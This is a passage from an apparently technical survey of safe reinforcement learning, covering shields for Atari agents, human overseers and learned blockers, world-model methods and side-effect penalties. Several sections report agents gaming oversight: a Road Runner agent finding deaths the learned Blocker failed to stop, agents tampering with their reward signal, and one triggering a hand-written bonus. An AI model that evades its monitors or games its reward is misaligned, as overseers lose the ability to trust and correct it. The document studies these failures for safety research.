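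Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents on two small grids, the water tank, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. Building the shield took no more than about two seconds for each task except Seaquest, for which they report no time. The shielded agents followed their rules throughout training, and in most of the tasks they also learned faster than unshielded ones.

Seaquest is the only one of these tasks with high-dimensional observations. The player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface for air, and the agent learned to do this from colour images of the screen. The shield instead read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. It enforced only two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers.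 Neither rule protected the submarine from enemies. That would have required a model of how they move.

The Seaquest results show that an agent can learn from pixels while a formally correct shield restricts its actions, as long as the safety rule depends on a few measurable quantities. Shielding is harder when the danger has to be identified from the image.

### Why the table cannot cover a screen

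A table of allowed actions needs an entry for every state. According to Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, the state of an Atari game consists of 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers. The memory alone is 1,024 bits, which allows

$$2^{1024} \approx 10^{308}$$

different states. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about $10^{290}$ seconds. Most of these combinations never occur in play, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

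A shield that worked from the screen would have an even larger space to cover. If each of the screen's 33,600 pixels (210 by 160) could only be black or white, there would be $2^{33{,}600}$ possible images, a number with more than 10,000 digits. The game can't produce more images than its memory has states, but a single image may fit many states. For example, one frame shows where an enemy is but not which way it is moving.

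An abstract model avoids the problem if someone can identify the few variables that matter for safety. Giacobbe and Kroening found this impractical for Atari games in general, because the rules of each game are hidden inside the emulator and the contents of its memory are hard to interpret. A shield can instead examine only the futures close to the present state when the agent has to act, rather than solving the whole game in advance. It can search for these futures in the emulator or in a learned model.

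### Searching ahead in the emulator

Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games. Some apply to many games, such as not losing a life. Others are specific to one game, such as keeping the gun from overheating in Assault or hitting at least one pin in Bowling. A program detects violations from the number of lives left, the score or the colours of particular pixels. Giacobbe and Kroening describe their choice of rules as highly subjective.

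They first tested seven trained agents without a shield, starting each game from 30 slightly different positions. Out of 301 combinations of agent and rule, the agent kept the rule from all 30 positions in only 72. All seven agents broke the same 24 of the 43 rules, including the one about the overheating gun, which an agent can obey by not firing for a moment. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer but were still not reliably safe.

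Their remedy, the bounded-prescience shield, runs the emulator ahead of the real game to test the next $H$ steps the agent would take. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent proceeds. Otherwise the shield returns to the current state and tries other sequences of actions, and the agent takes the action it ranks highest among those that begin a safe sequence. If every sequence leads to a violation, the agent takes its original action.

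With $n$ possible actions, the shield may have to try $n^H$ sequences. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so a look-ahead of 5 steps can require

$$18^5 \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

sequences, and a look-ahead of 10 about 3.6 trillion. The search is usually much shorter, because the agent's own course is often safe and the shield remembers unsafe paths from one step to the next.

Giacobbe and Kroening added a shield with a look-ahead of 5 to two agents, DQN and IQN. Both agents then obeyed all the "shallow" rules, meaning those where any violation could still have been avoided at some point in the ten frames before it. The agents needed no further training, and their rewards rose slightly on average.

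The shield made no difference for many other rules. DQN broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield, and IQN broke 21. In Bowling, for example, a short search fails because the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw, and the shield would have to predict the miss before the throw. A full search over 200 steps could involve about $10^{251}$ sequences.

This before-and-after comparison does not test safe exploration, because DQN and IQN received a shield only after training, when any harm they did while learning had already happened. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method too unwieldy to use during training on these games. The method also needs an exact copy of the environment that a program can run forwards and rewind, which is available for a video game but not for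 a street or a hospital ward.

### Searching ahead in a learned model

A world model is a learned predictor of what the environment will do next. Latent shielding, an earlier method, used one to look 15 steps ahead. It worked with the world model's compact description of the game instead of predicting whole images, which kept the computation low enough to run the search during training. Goodall and Belardinelli extended this method in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* and in a shorter paper, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023).

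Their agent starts without a model of the game, but after each step the environment labels that step as safe or unsafe, using the rules that Giacobbe and Kroening had written. From these labels and the images, the agent learns a world model and, as in Recovery RL, a task policy for earning reward and a separate fallback policy for avoiding violations. Two safety critics estimate the task policy's cost beyond the end of the world model's prediction.

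Before each action, the shield goes through the following steps:

1. It uses the world model to generate 512 possible futures. Each begins with the proposed action and then follows the task policy for 15 steps.
2. It uses the safety critics to extend the check to 30 steps, about two seconds of play.
3. It calculates the share of the 512 futures that are safe.
4. If the share is at least 99%, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses another.

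The shield blocks an action if at least six of 512 futures are unsafe, so about 99% must be safe. The official target is a 90% chance of staying safe for 30 steps. The difference of about nine percentage points is a margin for error in the estimate.

Goodall and Belardinelli calculated how many futures the shield needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable error in the estimated probability and $\delta$ the chance of a larger error. With a perfect model of the game, the number of futures $m$ must satisfy

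$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 328. With a learned model, part of the permitted error has to cover the model's own mistakes, and the requirement becomes

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

or 1,309 futures. Goodall and Belardinelli justify using only 512 with a similar bound that covers just the dangerous kind of error, in which the shield overestimates safety.

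The second formula also assumes that the learned model is almost right at every step, which is a harder condition to meet than the number of futures. The model's probability for any event must be within $\epsilon/n$ of the true one, where $n$ is the number of steps in the look-ahead. With $\epsilon = 0.09$ and 30 steps, the largest allowed error is 0.3 percentage points.

Goodall and Belardinelli also proved how many trials are enough to learn a model this accurate in an environment small enough for every state to be listed. In a grid where the agent has four moves and each can end in four cells, with the same $\delta$, their formula gives more than 14 million trials of each move in each cell. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula allows for the worst case. They give no such figure for Atari games. They argue that training the world model reduces its errors, and hope that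 the errors become small enough.

The table does, however, give total violations over the whole training run, which makes this a real test of exploration. Each agent played one run of 10 million steps in each game, and all three in the table use the world model DreamerV3.

| Game | What counts as a violation | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | Shield | Reduction by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
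| Assault | Getting hit, overheating the gun | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | Stepping out of bounds, shooting too early | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | Getting hit, running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 45% |

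The shield reduced violations in all five games, and by more than 90% in two of them. The shielded agent still broke its rule about once every 900 steps in Kung-Fu Master and about once every 76 in Enduro. Rainbow, an agent with neither a world model nor a shield, had fewer violations in Enduro (108,000) than the shielded agent, and Goodall and Belardinelli don't know why.

The comparison with the Lagrangian penalty is weak. The penalty's settings came from earlier work on Safety Gym, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that it may have performed poorly because it is sensitive to such settings. With a single run per game, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

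Safety did not reduce the agents' scores in this experiment. The best score rose from 14,738 to 44,467 in Assault and from 4,860 to 145,550 in Seaquest. An agent that stays alive in these games can also collect more points, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that safety and reward may not always align so well.

The shorter paper used the older world model DreamerV2 and a stricter rule for Seaquest, which also forbade surfacing with a diver while oxygen was plentiful. In Seaquest, the shield cut violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. In Assault, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 and the best score rose.

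The main weakness of a learned shield is that the agent has to commit violations before the shield can predict them, because the world model, safety critics and fallback policy all start untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest training these components beforehand on recorded or expert data, but that would bring back some of the prior knowledge the method was meant to do without.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn a small abstract model instead of a neural network. Their program records every sequence of actions the agent has tried and the results, and merges situations that seem to behave alike. It builds an ordinary shield from this model and updates the shield as training continues. The shield can therefore block an action the agent has never tried in a given situation if the same action caused harm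 in a similar one.

Merging situations too readily early on may cause the shield to ban safe actions and stop the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two situations only if a long stretch of experience supports the match. They also allow any action about which the model has no information, so the agent can still run into a new kind of danger. In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training. The method needs a finite set of distinct observations, so it can't handle pixel input on its own.

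### When the agent cannot see everything

The original shield requires the current state of its model as input, which a robot with a limited field of view often can't determine. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) instead tracks the belief support, the set of all states consistent with the agent's past actions and observations. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whatever it observes next.

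Suppose a robot in a dark corridor has narrowed its position to either one or two steps from a staircase. A step forward would be safe from two steps away but would cause a fall from one, so the shield forbids it. If the robot first feels for the wall and rules out the nearer position, only one possible state remains and the shield allows the step.

The designers must list every transition that can occur, but don't need to know how likely each one is. Carr and colleagues also require the shield to keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could never reach its goal. A rule that only forbids harm might let the agent enter a state where every further action is unsafe.

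The number of possible sets of states grows quickly with the number of states. The smallest of the six test environments, a maze with 37 states, has about 137 billion possible sets, and the largest environment has 5,976 states. Carr and colleagues computed the shields with a solver for logical constraints, which took between 2 and 167 seconds. All six environments are grids in which the agent has to avoid traps, evade or catch a moving robot, manage its fuel, or collect rocks.

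On average across the six environments, an unshielded agent broke its rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never broke it. An unshielded agent given the belief support (the set of states it could currently be in) as an extra observation still made unsafe choices, so better information about the present state was not enough to prevent violations.

Carr and colleagues also tested removing the shield, a step that caused problems for some of the safety components in the previous section. When they switched it off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent had 1,867 violations during the rest of training and 502 afterwards. When they phased it out by applying it less and less often, the figures fell to 27 and 5. By then the agent had learned most, but not all, of the safe behaviour. Phasing out the shield could be acceptable where it is overcautious and an occasional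 mistake does little damage, but not where one mistake is fatal.

The shield often sped up learning, because episodes lasted longer and reached the goal more often. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 with one. The shield can keep an agent away from danger but doesn't lead it to its goal, and it hardly improved learning in a task where the agent has to escape a faster robot. In that task, a random agent with a shield reached the door in only 8% of episodes.

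In the fuel task, a rover had to cross the grid without running out of energy. The shield made performance worse when episodes were very short, because the shielded rover turned back to recharge and ran out of time. The unshielded rover tried to reach the far corner without recharging, at the risk of running out of energy, and often succeeded.

### A ready-made tool, and its small grids

Few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, partly because building one requires expertise in formal methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) addresses this with TempestPy, a software library that computes a shield and connects it to standard training programs. The user supplies an abstract model, a safety rule and the highest acceptable risk.

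Unlike the shield for the water tank, this one can work with probabilities. It calculates the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$ and $h$ is the number of steps in the look-ahead, which can be infinite. The last term is the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps. If an action has a 10% chance of dropping the agent into lava, for instance, its risk is at least 0.1, however carefully the agent behaves afterwards. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above the user's threshold. If all of them are, it allows the least risky.

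The threshold applies to each decision, not to a whole episode, so the risks the shield permits can add up over many steps.

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the tool in two small grid environments. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few violations. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other grid, the agent must avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield assumes the opponent always makes the worst possible move, and its threshold was set to zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

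In both cases, the library generated the abstract model from the grid's definition, so the model was correct by construction. For any other environment, the user must write the model and a function that translates each observation into one of its states. With camera images, the proof of safety would hold only if that function recognised every hazard correctly.

Other researchers are extending shields to larger systems. Pranger and Könighofer cite 2025 work on rules that can describe continuous quantities, and on splitting the shield for a group of agents into smaller parts, each of which relies on assumptions about the others. TempestPy still has to store every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces. Its developers plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states with one formula, and to generate models automatically for the robot simulator Isaac Lab.

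## Learning from people which actions are dangerous

In almost all of the tests above, a program labels each unsafe step, and its labels are always right. Outside a simulator, people have to supply those labels. Human overseers prevented every catastrophe in two Atari games where the danger was easy to recognise. But the program that learned from the overseers did not reliably recognise more varied dangers, and rare dangers would have required months of human oversight. Harm that nobody has described is even harder to prevent, and the methods for doing so have reduced it without eliminating it.

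### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent from its first action. They define a catastrophic action as one the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer's decisions show the agent where the limits are, so nobody has to turn this definition into a formula.

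Their method has three stages:

1. A new agent plays the game at reduced speed. A person sees the screen and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person blocks it, a safe action takes its place, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. After about 4.5 hours, the game stops and a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays on permanently.

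A missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to stop an action even when the estimated risk was fairly low.

Dying in an Atari game does no real damage, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer can prevent all of these by stepping in at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

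Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which over ten million frames would mean 1,000 deaths instead of 50,000.

The Pong Blocker also worked with agents it had not trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by an agent with a different learning algorithm, and by one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

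### An agent that found a gap in the Blocker

Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it scores more points than it would on the second. The agent was therefore rewarded for finding ways to die that the Blocker didn't detect.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position differed from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

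Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a small number of wrong labels had evidently caused most of the deaths. The failure also shows that a Blocker's accuracy on past data is a poor guide to its safety, because the agent keeps changing its behaviour and, if harmful actions are rewarded, in effect searches for the ones the Blocker fails to stop.

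### Why the agent kept returning to danger

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the Blocker is still needed once the agent has learned which actions bring a penalty. They trained agents that kept receiving the penalties but were no longer blocked after the first few hours. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the three games.

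There were two likely causes in Pong. The agent picks actions partly at random, so it might choose a bad one by chance. It might also suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of what happens there. Saunders and colleagues separated the two causes by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker stopped.

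| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Agent still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Picks actions partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always picks its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not reduce its attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning. Switching off learning reduced them with or without the randomness, so forgetting was the main cause. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Without a Blocker, such an agent has to cause a new catastrophe from time to time to relearn the penalty.

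### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each of those examples. In Pong, this came to

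$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone, about once every 166 frames. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds},$$

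or about 110 days without a break. A safer agent would thus have needed some 600 times as much supervision to train the same Blocker.

Dangers that appear late in a task cause a similar problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the player can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

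Agents that learn from less experience would reach dangers in distant rooms sooner. But they would also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, which would leave fewer examples of dangerous actions. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that seek out danger early, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent nears something unfamiliar. In the second case, the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new danger.

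### Exploring in a learned copy of the world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people judge hypothetical behaviour so that they didn't have to wait for rare dangers to occur. Their method, ReQueST, had previously worked only in simple two-dimensional tasks, with automatic feedback instead of feedback from people.

The agent sees a three-dimensional arena through images of 96 by 72 pixels and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. Training goes through the following steps:

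1. Twenty contractors spend eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to visit every part of it, including the edges, without falling off. This produces about 10 million frames.
2. A world model learns from these recordings to predict the images that would follow any sequence of actions.
3. The world model generates 500 short videos of random behaviour. A contractor draws a curve under each to show how well the agent is doing at every moment, with the lowest possible value near the edge. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these curves.
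4. The program searches for imagined behaviour that the reward model rates very highly or very poorly. The contractor judges 200 of these videos, and the reward model trains again.
5. The agent enters the real arena. It imagines 128 possible courses of action, follows the most promising one for 50 steps, and then plans again.

The fourth step produces videos of behaviour that the reward model scores as good or bad, so nobody has to wait for the agent to get into danger. Judging took 10 hours in total, and most of the labour was the 160 hours of exploration.

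ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2, a standard agent without a world model. Even in the best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. It received a penalty of 1 for each fall, and penalties of 5 or 10 kept it from learning the task. All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes, and the finished agent rarely fell. But it was less capable, eating two of the three apples on average while R2D2 ate all three.

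Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, although neither it nor the world model had any experience of falling. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a danger without first experiencing it. However, the method depends on warning signs. The contractors could mark the area near the edge as bad, but there is no similar warning when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant it lets go.

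A second version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. R2D2's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so it learned to push them apart and hardly ate any apples. R2D2 had no penalty for touching the blocks, whereas ReQueST learned from contractors who had marked them as dangerous. The comparison therefore measures the value of the human judgements more than the difference between the two learning algorithms. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first version.

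The learned models had clear weaknesses. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the program gave when the predicted reward rose sharply and then dropped. The agent learned to trigger it by walking up to an apple, turning away and looking back.

The researchers had hoped to check the agent in the world model before letting it act for real, but the model wasn't accurate enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real task. They also assume that people can recognise danger when they see it. This assumption might fail if a future system tampered with its reward in a way no observer could detect.

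### Inferring the rule from what people avoid

People also reveal what is dangerous by the way they act. Suppose an experienced courier is known to want speed but always takes the 14-minute road around a park instead of the 10-minute road through it. Something about the park must then be off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this reasoning to recover a cost function from demonstrations, so an agent could in principle learn a rule before its first action.

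The conclusion is less certain when the courier's aims are also unknown. The park may be closed to vehicles, or the courier may just like the other road. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes this as the central difficulty, because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, and some include the wrong constraint. Its method learns a reward for the task together with a remainder that penalises ways of doing the task that the demonstrator avoided. The remainder can then serve as a constraint when a robot handles objects that move differently from the one in the demonstrations.

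An alternative is to infer a single reward that covers everything, then extract the constraint from it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this may be no easier, because it requires the correct penalty weight, and finding that weight is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

### Letting a pretrained model judge danger

A pretrained model that could recognise danger in an image could cheaply replace the human judge. Tayal and Nambi's written safety rubric, described above, is one attempt at this. *SafeDojo* instead estimates collision risk from its video model's internal representations, whereas most earlier methods that plan in imagination need designers to define a cost in advance. Three 2026 papers by Tetteh and Fleming show how hard it can be to tell whether such a judge works.

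The first, Tetteh and Fleming's *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. It compared images from driving simulators with captions, such as one describing a racing car about to hit a barrier. The average danger score then helped set the penalty weight in PPO-Lagrangian. In medium traffic, the share of episodes with very high costs fell from 41% to 26%. In one recorded drive, the danger score rose several steps before a collision, and Tetteh and Fleming concluded that CLIP could detect danger in advance.

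Their September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, did not support this. With more test episodes, the catastrophe rate in medium traffic was 28% with CLIP and 26% without it. On the racing track, as noted above, CLIP's scores gave no early warning. Even a perfect warning would have helped little, because the method averaged the scores over 20,000 training steps, which hid when they changed. The CLIP term in the penalty weight update was also tiny, never exceeding 0.005, while the gap between the cost and its budget was typically about 15.

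In June, the best version of the method had stood out on the racing track for earning a return of about 32 within its cost budget. That figure included the bonus from CLIP, and without the bonus the return was only 0.06.

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming examined what the score measures. They applied it to recordings of racing agents that had never received it, so the score could not have influenced the driving. This time they looked at the difference between the scores for safe and dangerous captions. This difference began to fall about 20 steps before a collision. It fell by 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away, but by only 0.34 when they were near, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

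Further tests by Tetteh and Fleming showed that the score mainly reflected how closely the image resembled a racing car on a track, the scene all of the original captions described. A car leaving its proper course matches those captions less closely and is also more likely to crash. When they negated the safe captions, the score behaved almost exactly as before. When they used captions about unrelated scenes, it rose before collisions instead of falling. The signal disappeared when the camera was moved from the car to overhead, although in another task only the overhead cameras produced a signal.

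Retraining driving agents with a constant in place of CLIP's confidence score made no detectable difference to the catastrophe rate. An improvement in safety therefore doesn't prove that the judge detected any danger.

The main tests used a small version of CLIP, a model from 2021. With a larger version and the same captions, the danger score did rise before collisions, so stronger models may well score danger more accurately. Researchers would still have to test them separately from the agents they train.

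### Do constraints only move the problem?

A designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, for example by leaving out a hazard, so the critics' objection from the start of the report applies here.

Ray and colleagues first replied that people can teach costs as well as rewards. The Blocker is close to an example, since it learned a prohibition from a person's decisions. Rahtz and colleagues combined danger and task success in one reward, and wrote that comparing this with a learned constraint would be invaluable.

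Later experiments give some support to their second reply, a conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program inferred constraints from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged ant and applied them to two other robots, a point robot with a different task and an ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods transferred so badly that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without constraints.

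*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) tested transfer between gridworlds with different layouts. The program learned penalties for certain colours and actions from 50 demonstrations in one grid, then received 50 more in another. It learned faster and earned more reward when it started with the penalties from the first grid than when it started without them. The Pong Blocker's success with unfamiliar agents is further evidence of transfer, although the game and the forbidden zone stayed the same.

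None of these experiments compared a transferred constraint with a transferred reward, so they don't show that constraints transfer better. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and that a reward learned in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another. The paper proves that a learned reward can transfer to any new environment if the demonstrations come from at least two experts whose environments respond differently enough to their actions. With one expert, it guarantees transfer only for small changes to the environment. Inferred constraints are ambiguous in a similar way, as the example of the courier in the park shows.

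Transfer also requires a reliable way to detect when a rule is about to be broken, even if the rule itself makes sense everywhere. For example, a factory robot and a delivery robot can share the instruction not to strike people, but each must be able to tell when it is about to do so. The crash captions used with CLIP applied equally well from every camera position, but CLIP's score still changed with the camera.

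### Harm that nobody listed

Even a rule that transfers perfectly covers only the harm it describes. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to tell it to avoid the vase in its path. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built *SafeLife 1.0*, an environment to test whether agents avoid such side effects without being told about them.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which are often fragile and don't affect the reward.

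The hidden safety score measures how much the agent has disturbed the green cells by comparing the grid at the end of the episode with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley forbid penalising the agent during training for touching green cells. They point out that such a penalty would easily teach it to leave them alone, but real side effects are too numerous to list.

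Agents trained with PPO learned to do the tasks but caused large side effects. Damage fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped acting aimlessly, and then levelled off even as the agents became more efficient. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This helped somewhat in levels where nothing moved by itself. In levels with "spawners", which create new cells at random, the penalty also applied to changes the agent hadn't caused, and the agent preferred to destroy the spawners.

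Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a less direct penalty. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), discourages actions that change what the agent could achieve later. With one extra goal, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. $Q(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue the extra goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If the agent could earn 7 points towards the extra goal after waiting but only 2 after smashing something, for example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5. Gains count as well as losses, so the agent has no reason to gather extra power over its surroundings.

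The extra goal is unrelated to safety. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learns to compress each image of the game into a single number. The extra goal is to make that number large. Turner and colleagues suspect that this works because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to reach, so almost any of them can be used to detect the damage.

The table compares the resulting agents with ordinary PPO agents on four SafeLife tasks.

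| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

In the three tasks without spawners, the simple penalty for changed cells prevented side effects as well as AUP or better, but it reduced the reward more. With spawners, the agent usually wandered around and earned no reward under this penalty. AUP's advantage was clearest there, where the world changes without the agent's help, as the real world does.

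These results partly support both sides of the specification debate. A reusable list of prohibitions would not have protected the green cells unless somebody had thought to include them, which favours the critics. But one general penalty removed between a quarter and almost three quarters of the damage without anyone having to describe it first. Turner and colleagues see their method as compatible with constraints, so designers could use it alongside rules for the dangers they do know about.

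AUP does not solve safe exploration, however. The standard schedule applies no penalty for the first 1.1 million of 5 million steps, then starts it at a hundredth of its final size. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. They also tested the agents on their training levels, usually eight, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When they made the penalty large enough, the agent stopped moving.

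Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, studied how to compare an agent's actions with doing nothing. They reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, such as putting flowers in a vase, which requires leaving the vase intact. A rule against all irreversible actions would be simpler, but it would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. Ray and colleagues likewise objected that such a rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The rule would also add no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen once the agent had broken an egg.

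This also gives the agent an incentive to interfere with other people. For example, it has a reason to take away a person's meal, because eating the meal would make every future task involving that food impossible. Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. They proved that this works in environments without randomness, but tested it only in gridworlds.

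They also found that it matters when the imagined inaction begins. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so AUP gives the robot no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that the same weakness could affect a self-driving car. If the car treats doing nothing at each moment as the least disruptive choice, it may stop steering in the middle of a journey.

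## Learned world models with a cautious fallback policy

An agent with a learned model of its environment can simulate a risky action before taking it. But the model is least reliable in places the agent has never been, which is also where unfamiliar dangers are. The learned shields for Atari games had this problem, since their agents had to commit violations before the shields could predict them. The methods in this section estimate the uncertainty in the model's predictions and assume the worst where it is high.

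For small systems such as a pendulum, researchers have proved that a learned model with a cautious fallback policy keeps an agent safe while it learns. Similar methods that use neural networks have kept average safety penalties within a set limit throughout training on simulated robots, in tasks with camera images and on a real race car. However, the proofs don't cover these larger versions, and most of the neural-network methods needed either a starting policy that was already safe or a period of data collection in which safety violations didn't count.

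### Assuming the worst

One way to measure uncertainty is to train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same data and compare their predictions. Suppose five networks predict how far a car will travel before it stops. On a road where the car has often braked, all five predictions are close to 2 metres. On wet grass, where it has never braked, they are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 metres. If there is a wall 6 metres ahead, the car would stop in time according to the average prediction of 4.2 metres, but one network predicts a crash. A pessimistic agent would stay off the grass until it had more data.

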